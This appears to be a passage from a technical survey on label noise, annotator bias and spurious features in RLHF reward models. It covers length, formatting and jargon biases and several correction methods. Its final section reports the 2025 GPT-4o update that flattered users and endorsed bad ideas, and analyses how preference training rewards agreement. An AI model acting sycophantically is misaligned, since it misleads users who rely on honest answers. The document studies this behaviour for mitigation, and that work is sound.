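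A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) separates random noise from labeller bias, using 20 features. It adds the noise to the difference between two answers' scores. A biased labeller scores answers with the weights $w^*+\mu v$, where $w^*$ are the true weights, $v$ is a fixed direction and $\mu$ is the strength of the bias. More data averages out the noise but not the bias. A preference for answers that agree with the user would be a bias of this kind.

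### Annotators under strain

Working conditions might also tilt preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from strained annotators, and strain changes the probability of a choice by $\delta$, the average probability becomes

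$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, labels for a pair that would otherwise split evenly split 53 to 47 instead. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.12 where there should be none. In an idealised model of policy training, the odds of producing the favoured answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. At $\lambda=0.1$, that factor is 3.3.

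Hiring more annotators would not remove the shift. If they share vendors and schedules, their judgements may be correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 annotators are split into groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

All of these numbers are illustrative, and the empirical evidence for the argument comes from related work. Studies and press reports have documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who see disturbing material at high volume with little support. Nobody has shown that the same conditions are common in preference ranking, or that strain changes which answers people choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating answers increases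 with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only the companies have. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but could not show that annotators' strain had caused any difference between the stages.

### Losses that assume a constant error rate

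If annotators flip a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, a developer can correct the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{given}}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{flipped}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{given}}$ is the loss on the recorded label and $\ell_{\text{flipped}}$ is the loss on the opposite label. Let $a$ be the loss on the true label and $b$ the loss on the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a$ with probability $\varepsilon$. On average, the terms in $b$ cancel and leave $(1-2\varepsilon)a$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $a$, so the corrected loss has the same average as the loss on clean labels.

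Label smoothing replaces the minus sign in the corrected loss with a plus and drops the denominator. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but it limits the model's confidence instead of trying to undo the errors. If the model gives the recorded choice probability $p$, the ordinary residual is $1-p$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, label smoothing changes the residual to $0.8-p$, so training stops at $p=0.8$. The corrected loss changes it to $1.33-p$, which never reaches zero, so a model large enough to memorise a flipped pair will keep widening the score gap in the wrong direction.

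Neither loss removes the lean towards length. The table shows the weights in the invented example for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Loss | Quality | Length | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.47 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 0.34 | 31% |
| Noise-corrected | 2.45 | 1.21 | 50% |

The correction divides every deviation from an even split by the same number, $1-2\varepsilon$, so it enlarges deviations due to length as well as those due to quality. With the true average error rate of 0.2, it raises the share of pairs won by the longer answer from 58 to 63 per cent. It also turns the 88 per cent into an impossible 113 per cent, so the weights have no finite best value.

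In this example, the longer answer wins 88 per cent of the time when it is better and 28 per cent of the time when it is worse. A developer who knew both rates could use them with the overall win rate of 58 per cent to calculate that the longer answer really is better half the time, since $(0.58-0.28)/(0.88-0.28) = 0.5$. Estimating the two rates requires a sample of pairs with reliable labels, and the developer must first suspect that length affects the labels.

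### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The method of Cao and colleagues, RE-PO, estimates error rates from the preference data themselves. It uses expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating which labels are right and updating the model. Let $a_k$ be the probability that annotator $k$ records the true preference, and $p$ the model's current probability for the recorded choice. The method first computes the probability that the label is right:

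$$c=\frac{p\,a_k}{p\,a_k+(1-p)(1-a_k)}$$

It then trains the model with $c$ as the target instead of 1 and sets $a_k$ to the average of $c$ over the annotator's labels. The practical version does this gradually, one batch at a time.

With $a_k=0.9$ and a model that gives both choices equal probability, $c$ is 0.9, as in label smoothing. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.02, $c$ falls to 0.155. The residual is then about 0.14 instead of 0.98, so the label has about a seventh of its usual effect. This reduction helps if the label is a slip, but it is harmful if the label is correct and the model is badly wrong about the pair.

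Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on direct preference optimization (DPO) and three related objectives. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They evaluated the policies with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives Llama-3-8B's win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length.

| Objective | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
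|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

The noise-corrected version of DPO, rDPO, reached 37.3 per cent, less than uncorrected DPO. RE-PO improved on the standard version in all four rows, but label smoothing did better than RE-PO with SimPO. Reward models produced the labels, so the table does not measure how well the methods handle human error.

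A further test used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8 to 31.8. It is unclear how much of this came from knowing who had labelled what, because the gains with DPO were similar on the data in the table, where RE-PO treated all labels as the work of one annotator. Those gains were 3.3 points for Llama and 7 for Mistral. The gain also depends on the starting value for reliability. For Mistral, starting at 0.9 gave the 7-point gain, but starting at 0.75 or 0.99 gave less than 3 points.

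Cao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. They also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could rate the wrong labels as reliable. A shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can cause this. Suppose the model gives the longer answer a 90 per cent chance of winning in hard pairs. An annotator with no preference for length picks it half the time, and a typical annotator picks it 70 per cent of the time. If both start with an estimated reliability of 0.9, one full update lowers the first annotator's to 0.74 but the second's only to 0.84, so the less biased annotator's labels then count for less.

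Reliability models of this kind go back to one that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts their assumption of a single true label with later evidence that people disagree in reproducible ways on subjective questions. When they do, a reliability model will treat annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable.

### Split votes and graded preferences

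If several people judge each pair, a developer can use soft labels, which record the split instead of the majority, so a vote of three to two becomes a target of 0.6. This assumes that the split is meaningful. Majority votes can strengthen a bias that annotators share, and soft labels avoid this. In the invented example, if three independent annotators judge every pair and the same 40 per cent of pairs are hard for all of them, the longer answer wins the majority vote in 61 per cent of pairs. Soft labels keep the figure at 58 per cent, the same as single labels but still above 50.

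A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split only as a small gap between scores. It learns the same gap of 0.4 whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60 per cent strongly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore give each answer an average score $r$ and a spread $s$:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

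where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine these values, because doubling every $r$ and $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each answer, which record whether it exceeds a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the higher one half the time. If it exceeds the lower one 84 per cent of the time, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If it does so only 69 per cent of the time, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

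This improved results on four datasets with divided votes. But the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so any bias in those models would carry over. The bell curve also fits poorly when people form two firmly opposed groups.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Developers have often used such grades by rule of thumb. The team behind Llama 2 demanded larger score gaps for stronger preferences, and the team behind HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a mistaken "significantly better" did three times the damage of a mistaken "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn thresholds $\zeta_k$ between the grades:

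$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-(r_A-r_B))$$

The formula treats a grade one step off as a smaller error than a reversed preference. The trained models predicted about 85 per cent of held-out grades to within one step. The formula also assumes that all annotators use the same thresholds. If one person's "slightly better" is another's "significantly better", the model will treat their different use of the labels as a difference in quality. A bias towards longer responses also affects the grades, and no choice of thresholds removes it.

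### Discarding suspicious pairs

The simplest correction is to delete pairs that look wrong. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network lost more reward as simulated comparisons became more ambiguous, and the paper concludes that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. The experiment shows that noise does harm but did not test a filter, so it is only indirect evidence that filtering helps.

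A common filter removes pairs whose labels strongly conflict with a trained model's predictions, treating every such label as an error. Suppose 10,000 pairs include 300 labelling mistakes and 20 pairs in which a fluent, detailed answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Annotators with medical training chose the plainer answer in those 20, but the model scores the fluent one higher. The filter deletes all 320 pairs. Although 94 per cent of the deleted labels were wrong, the filter has also removed all the evidence about doses. Sending the flagged pairs to a second expert would cost more but keep that evidence.

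Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to decide which labels to drop. They train on single answers with a good or bad label. Matching the label of answer $i$ with the model's prediction for answer $j$ costs

$$C_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(y_i,\hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a numerical summary of the text, $y_i$ the label and $\hat r_j$ the prediction. A label is cheap to match if the model makes the same judgement about similar texts. The method matches only a share $\kappa$ of the labels, the cheapest ones, and trains on those. Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. If the 48 per cent for SHP mostly reflects a weak classifier, this rule would throw away nearly half of a largely usable dataset.

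The method was tested by flipping 20 per cent of the labels in the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise. The table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each model explained, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the results for a version of the method that ignores how similar the texts are.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | Optimal transport | Without text similarity |
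|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.279 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 | 0.450 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Most of the improvement remained without text similarity, so it came mainly from dropping labels that the model fit poorly. Policies trained with the resulting reward model also scored slightly higher on three safety tests. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the example, but they tested the method by flipping labels at fixed rates, so their results don't show how it handles errors concentrated on hard cases.

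The method assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if errors resemble a real pattern. Its effect on the lean towards longer answers would depend on how the hard pairs are distributed. If they are scattered among easy ones, the right choice has a 72 per cent majority even when the shorter answer is better, and dropping the minority labels would remove the lean. If the hard pairs resemble each other, perhaps because they all concern tax law, the longer answer has a 70 per cent majority among them, and the method would tend to drop the labels of annotators who correctly chose the shorter one.

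## Reward models that favour long and formatted answers

In the invented example of hard pairs, annotators who could not judge quality picked the longer answer, and the reward model gave length more than a third of the weight it gave quality. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that length also correlated with the recorded preferences in real preference datasets. In *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer was the longer one in about 60 per cent of the 700,000 pairs used to train a reward model, and a model that only counted words would get those labels right without using the prompt.

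Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for similar biases across several features in 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for technical jargon was 54.4 per cent.

### Pairs made by rewriting twice

To see what reward models had learned from these data, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four models trained on Skywork, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer twice to make a counterfactual pair, and the reward models scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The questions used to test vagueness were about research on language processing, and three of the researchers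 judged those pairs themselves.

| Feature added | Reward models scored it higher | Most people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (such as lists) | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Across these four features and flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6 per cent, and above 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the last row, they would have disagreed on 49 per cent of the jargon pairs, so the models' choices on jargon predicted people's choices no better than chance.

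Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with the preferences. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. On average, the models favoured these features and people slightly disliked them, although people liked structure. The two averages are directly comparable because they come from the same rewritten pairs.

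People agreed more about some features than others. The paper measures agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Agreement was 85.7 per cent for vagueness but only 71.9 per cent for length. Random voting would give between 71 and 75 per cent, depending on how often people chose a tie. The majority vote on any single length pair is therefore close to noise, and even an ideal reward model would often disagree with it. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because people preferred the longer answer in only about 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, which chance would rarely produce.

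The rewrites don't always isolate one feature either. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is also split into labelled topics, so a model could have favoured it for its format. The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery, presumably a copying error, since that instruction would have left both answers structured.

### Why 65.5 and 89.5 per cent are not comparable

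Annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of training pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 89.5 per cent of test pairs. This gap may come from differences between the two sets of pairs rather than from training having amplified a modest preference. Answers in the 2,500 training pairs also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, and those differences often outweighed format. Each test pair contains two versions of one answer, which differ in little besides format.

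A reward model could learn the tilt towards structure in its training data exactly and still favour the structured answer in every test pair. A 65.5 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.64 points. If two answers differ only in structure, the structured one scores 0.64 points higher each time, and the test counts only which answer scores higher. In practice, rewriting leaves other differences between the answers. If these follow a bell curve and are a little under a third as large as in ordinary pairs, a weight on structure that gives 65.5 per cent in training gives about 89 per cent in the test.

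People who saw the rewritten pairs chose the structured answer about as often as the models did. The study's most striking pair of numbers is therefore about structure, the feature on which models and people agreed most.

The results for jargon are better evidence of a spurious feature. Annotators slightly favoured jargon in the training pairs, but when answers were rewritten to differ only in jargon, people preferred the version with more of it only a fifth of the time. One explanation is that knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms, so annotators favoured answers with jargon for their knowledge. Nothing in the training pairs would lead a reward model to credit the knowledge and not the vocabulary. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that jargon stands out more when nothing else differs.

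### What persists in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones that score near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Their length test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, they collected a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

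| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored long solutions higher. The newer models wrongly scored long solutions lower, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers from those models' training data. Some of the drop may instead be due to errors that an 8-billion-parameter model introduced when it wrote the padded versions.

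On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, the newer models' scores still rose with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Part of this correlation may be justified, since some requests need long answers and good answers to them earn high scores. The same model's measured length bias can therefore be negative on mathematics and positive on mixed requests.

Other surface features still affect scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the five models ranked it above an incorrect answer less often, by about 23 percentage points on average. All five did better when the correct option was in certain positions in a list. Their scores also correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the style of a particular language model, at about 0.1 on average, though the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual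 language models.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can try to lower a feature's weight with extra training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They continued training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. Because only the rejected answer has the feature, each pair pushes the feature's weight down.

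Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The effect varied greatly between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The models already favoured structure as much as people do, and the extra pairs made them favour it less than people do. The extra pairs only count against a feature, so they contain no information about how much of it people like. A developer therefore has to choose the number of pairs and then compare the result with human judgements.

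The share of pairs in which the models scored the longer answer higher fell by 15 points, but the models agreed with the human majority hardly more often. One would expect this if the majority vote on a single length pair is mostly noise. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced how often the models favoured long answers from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent. It also reduced how often they favoured jargon from 47.5 to about 23 per cent, close to the human rate of 20.9 per cent. The training lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 per cent.

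Bharadwaj and colleagues add the feature to an answer that was already worse, so a model can fit many of the new pairs by quality alone. If the chosen answer is three points better and jargon adds half a point to the rejected one, the gap is still 2.5 points and the residual is only 0.08. If the chosen answer is only half a point better, the same jargon closes the gap and the residual is 0.5. Counterfactual pairs are therefore most useful when the two answers are close in quality.

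Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers at other lengths while keeping their content, then scored the results with a three-billion-parameter reward model. They counted a pair as biased if most of the rewrites reversed the model's original ranking. This happened in 47 per cent of nearly 50,000 pairs, but they had selected pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly longer, so the share in ordinary data is probably lower. For the biased pairs, they matched the two answers in length and trained the model to prefer the one that then scored higher. They also added pairs of equal length in which GPT-4o-mini had made the content of one answer worse.

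The main test used real votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The uncorrected reward model ranked 24.9 per cent of these pairs correctly and the retrained one 49.3 per cent, about the same as chance. All the models also scored between 48 and 51 per cent on RewardBench, so the correction seems to have removed a preference for length without adding much ability to recognise quality. Even so, a policy trained with the retrained model won 37.2 per cent of comparisons with a reference model after adjustment for length, up from 19.0 per cent, and its answers were about half as long. A reward model no better than chance should not produce such a gain, so RewardBench may not measure what the retrained model learned.

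### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Unlike counterfactual rewriting, RRM (robust reward model), a method by Liu and colleagues, doesn't require a developer to name the feature in advance. Liu and colleagues observe that an answer's quality depends on the prompt, while artifacts such as its length, bold type or opening phrase can be seen without the prompt. To separate the two, they add answers that belong to other prompts to the reward model's training data.

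For each training pair, RRM draws two other pairs at random. This gives six answers and fifteen comparisons under the original prompt, fourteen of them new. In eight of the new comparisons, only one answer was written for the prompt, and RRM labels that answer the winner, even if annotators had rejected it in its own pair. The other six compare two answers written for other prompts, and RRM labels them as ties.

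Over the whole dataset, every answer wins four of those eight comparisons on average and loses four, so no property of an answer alone can predict the winner in them. Suppose that in 1,000 original pairs, a stock phrase opens 100 of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. The phrase then looks like a perfect sign of quality. The 8,000 new comparisons add 380 in which only the winner has the phrase and 380 in which only the loser does. Of the 860 comparisons where only one answer has the phrase, that answer now wins 480, or 56 per cent.

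Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers, then trained a standard reward model and an RRM on the resulting data. They then added the phrase to some of a language model's candidate answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did.

Most of the new comparisons were too easy, so for their main experiment they took a random half and kept only those on which a first reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This resembles Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong. Mislabelled examples should be less of a problem here, though, because an answer to a different question is almost always worse.

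The average score on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy improved most on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but fell on reasoning from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which could explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell. Another possible cause is that the new comparisons mainly teach a model to recognise off-topic answers, which doesn't help with reasoning pairs, where both solutions are on topic and one contains a mistake.

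RRM also treats some real merits as artifacts. Clear sentences and correct spelling, like bold type, can be seen without the prompt, so they don't help predict the winner in the added comparisons. The original pairs still favour clear writing, but they make up less than a third of the enlarged training set.

### A separate score for length

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum is trained to predict the annotators' choices. Additional loss terms push the length score to follow the answer's length and penalise correlation between length and the quality score. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score. Zhou and colleagues used a similar idea for toxicity, where a simple classifier accounted for the effect of swear words during training.

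Liu and colleagues compared ODIN, RRM and a standard reward model by using each to train a policy from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model. The table shows the policies' results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

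Both corrections shortened the answers by more than a quarter and greatly raised the adjusted win rate, but ODIN lowered the plain win rate by four points. When Liu and colleagues left the ties out of RRM, its results hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues got a much worse result from ODIN. With a smaller language model, the policy trained with ODIN had an adjusted win rate of 12.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model. In both papers, the researchers who tested ODIN were promoting a rival method, and the two papers used different base models and opponents. There is too little evidence to say how well ODIN works in general.

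ODIN handles only the feature a developer has named. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this limitation by splitting the network's internal summary of an answer into two parts without specifying what belongs in either. The reward depends on only one part. A second output predicts the annotators' choices from the other part, and training alters the network to make those predictions fail. Everything that helps predict the choices should then end up in the part that determines the reward.

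However, length does help to predict the choices. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, this rule alone gives no reason to keep length out of the reward. The method also limits how much information the reward part can hold, which might remove weak predictors. The paper reports less sensitivity to length, but the limit could remove a rare core feature as easily as a weak spurious one.

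### Removing a direction after training

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They call their method mechanistic reward shaping. It takes the network's final activations $h$ for padded correct solutions and for short correct ones, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that represents padding. The method then removes each answer's component in that direction:

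$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of these activations, this amounts to a change of weights, because

$$w^\top h' = \left[w-(w^\top p)\,p\right]^\top h$$

The new weights have no component along the direction $p$. This is a form of last-layer correction that removes one component of the old weights instead of fitting new ones to balanced data.

The gap between short and padded solutions narrowed in all five models. For the AllenAI model, accuracy with padded solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while accuracy with short ones stayed at about 82. For the Llama version of Skywork V2, accuracy with padded solutions rose only from 67.7 to 69.8 per cent. The old DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, which also closed its gap, because it had never been able to identify correct solutions.

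Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues call this no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the best and fifth-best models on the leaderboard. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

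The direction depends on the texts used to find it. On RewardBench 2, correcting with the direction found from mathematics problems reduced the old model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, as intended. The same correction increased the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 because it undid a penalty on long answers. For open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues computed new directions from similar requests, and the adjusted win rate then improved for four of the five models.

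Removing a direction from a reward model can also make its score less sensitive to quality. Suppose the model's weights point exactly along a quality direction $q$, which overlaps with the padding direction $p$ so that $p^\top q=0.5$. After the correction, a one-unit improvement in quality adds only $1-0.5^2=0.75$ points to the score. With an overlap of 0.9, it adds 0.19. Fein and colleagues found that the method failed when applied to agreement with the user, which they attribute to this kind of overlap. Length seems to overlap less with quality on mathematics problems, but those are the problems where extra length is least useful.

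### When the longer answer is better

A request for a detailed travel plan needs a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city, so a correction that lowers the score of every long answer will sometimes penalise the better answer. Fein and colleagues, citing *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), note that existing length corrections often overcorrect and so perform poorly.

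*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows the trade-off in detail by comparing three corrections to FsfairX, an open reward model. The simplest subtracts one point from the score for every 1,000 characters. Another estimates from many answers how the score varies with length, then subtracts that trend. The third, introduced in the paper, finds neurons whose activity follows length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or overlap with the prompt, and fixes these neurons at their median values. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers.

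| Correction | Better answer has more elaborate style | Better answer is plainer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracted trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the trend raised accuracy by 30 points where the better answer was plain and lowered it by 29 where the better answer was elaborate. This reversed the model's bias and left overall accuracy unchanged. The fixed penalty did somewhat better overall. The neuron method avoided the trade-off but barely changed the model.

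The net effect of a length penalty depends on how strongly the reward model favoured long answers and on which answers the test set contains. On RewardBench, the fixed penalty raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7 to 89.7 per cent. Accuracy rose seven points on pairs where the better answer was shorter and fell less than two where it was longer. A smaller reward model, which had no accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair before the penalty, gained 1.7 points on one kind and lost 1.8 on the other, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Developers should therefore measure a model's preference for length before correcting it, and report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse.

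RRM has the advantage that it does not penalise length itself. In its added comparisons, long answers win as often as short ones, but a long answer can still win when the prompt calls for one, and in principle the reward model can learn which prompts do. Liu and colleagues did not test this separately. A direct test would need human judgements on requests that clearly ask for either long or short answers.

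Whether the fixed penalty helps depends on how success is measured. Shinoda and colleagues used the smaller reward model to label training data for Llama-3-8B. With the penalty, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the usual measure, rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent, while its plain win rate fell from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. The adjustment estimates how much length contributed to the judge's choices and removes that contribution, on the assumption that none of it was deserved. Where the longer answers were more useful, the plain win rate is the fairer measure.

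## Reward for agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Unlike an answer's length, it has no measure as simple as a word count.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post on 29 April, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a second post on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

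OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point from an answer that endorses a user's mistake, and the rating signal adds 1.5. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the total weight, the answer loses 0.5 points. If it has 50 per cent, the answer gains 0.25 points, even though the main signal still subtracts 1 point before weighting.

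OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The user trial could hardly have exposed the error in the new reward signal, because both measured whether people liked an answer at the time.

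Paid annotators can reward agreement too. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate answers from part of the HH-RLHF preference data on features such as truthfulness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these ratings which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Because the regression holds the other features fixed, this is stronger evidence that annotators reward agreement than a plain correlation would be. But users are often right, so if the language model misjudged truthfulness, some of the apparent preference for agreement could have been a preference for truthful answers.

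### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when training on preferences gives weight to a feature of this kind. They study log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{\,w^\top h(x,y)}$$

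For such a policy, DPO becomes logistic regression on the difference $d$ between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. A linear reward model uses the same formula, with starting weights of zero and a scaling constant of 1, so the results apply to both. The formulas below are for the reward model, which is the simpler case.

Let $\mu$ be the average of $d$ over all pairs, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $dd^\top$, which contains the average square of each feature difference and the average product of every two. Training stops when the average of $(1-\sigma(w^\top d))\,d$ is zero. For small scores, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac z4$, with an error below 0.02 as long as $z$ is between −1 and 1. The condition then becomes

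$$\tfrac12\mu-\tfrac14\Sigma w=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Take one core feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, agreement with the user. Scale both so that their differences have an average square of 1, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. The weight on agreement is

$$w_s=\frac{2(\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average difference in accuracy and $\mu_s$ the average difference in agreement. The formula contains both routes that Moya and colleagues identify. Agreement can get weight because chosen answers agree with the user more than rejected ones do ($\mu_s\neq0$), or because agreement is correlated with accuracy ($\rho\neq0$).

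If $\rho=0.6$, $\mu_c=0.2$ and $\mu_s=0$, the weights are 0.625 for accuracy and −0.375 for agreement. Agreement gets a negative weight even though chosen and rejected answers agree with the user equally often. More accurate answers also tend to agree more, so if annotators had cared only about accuracy, the chosen answers would have agreed more than the rejected ones. They did not, so the model fits the data by lowering an answer's score for agreement.

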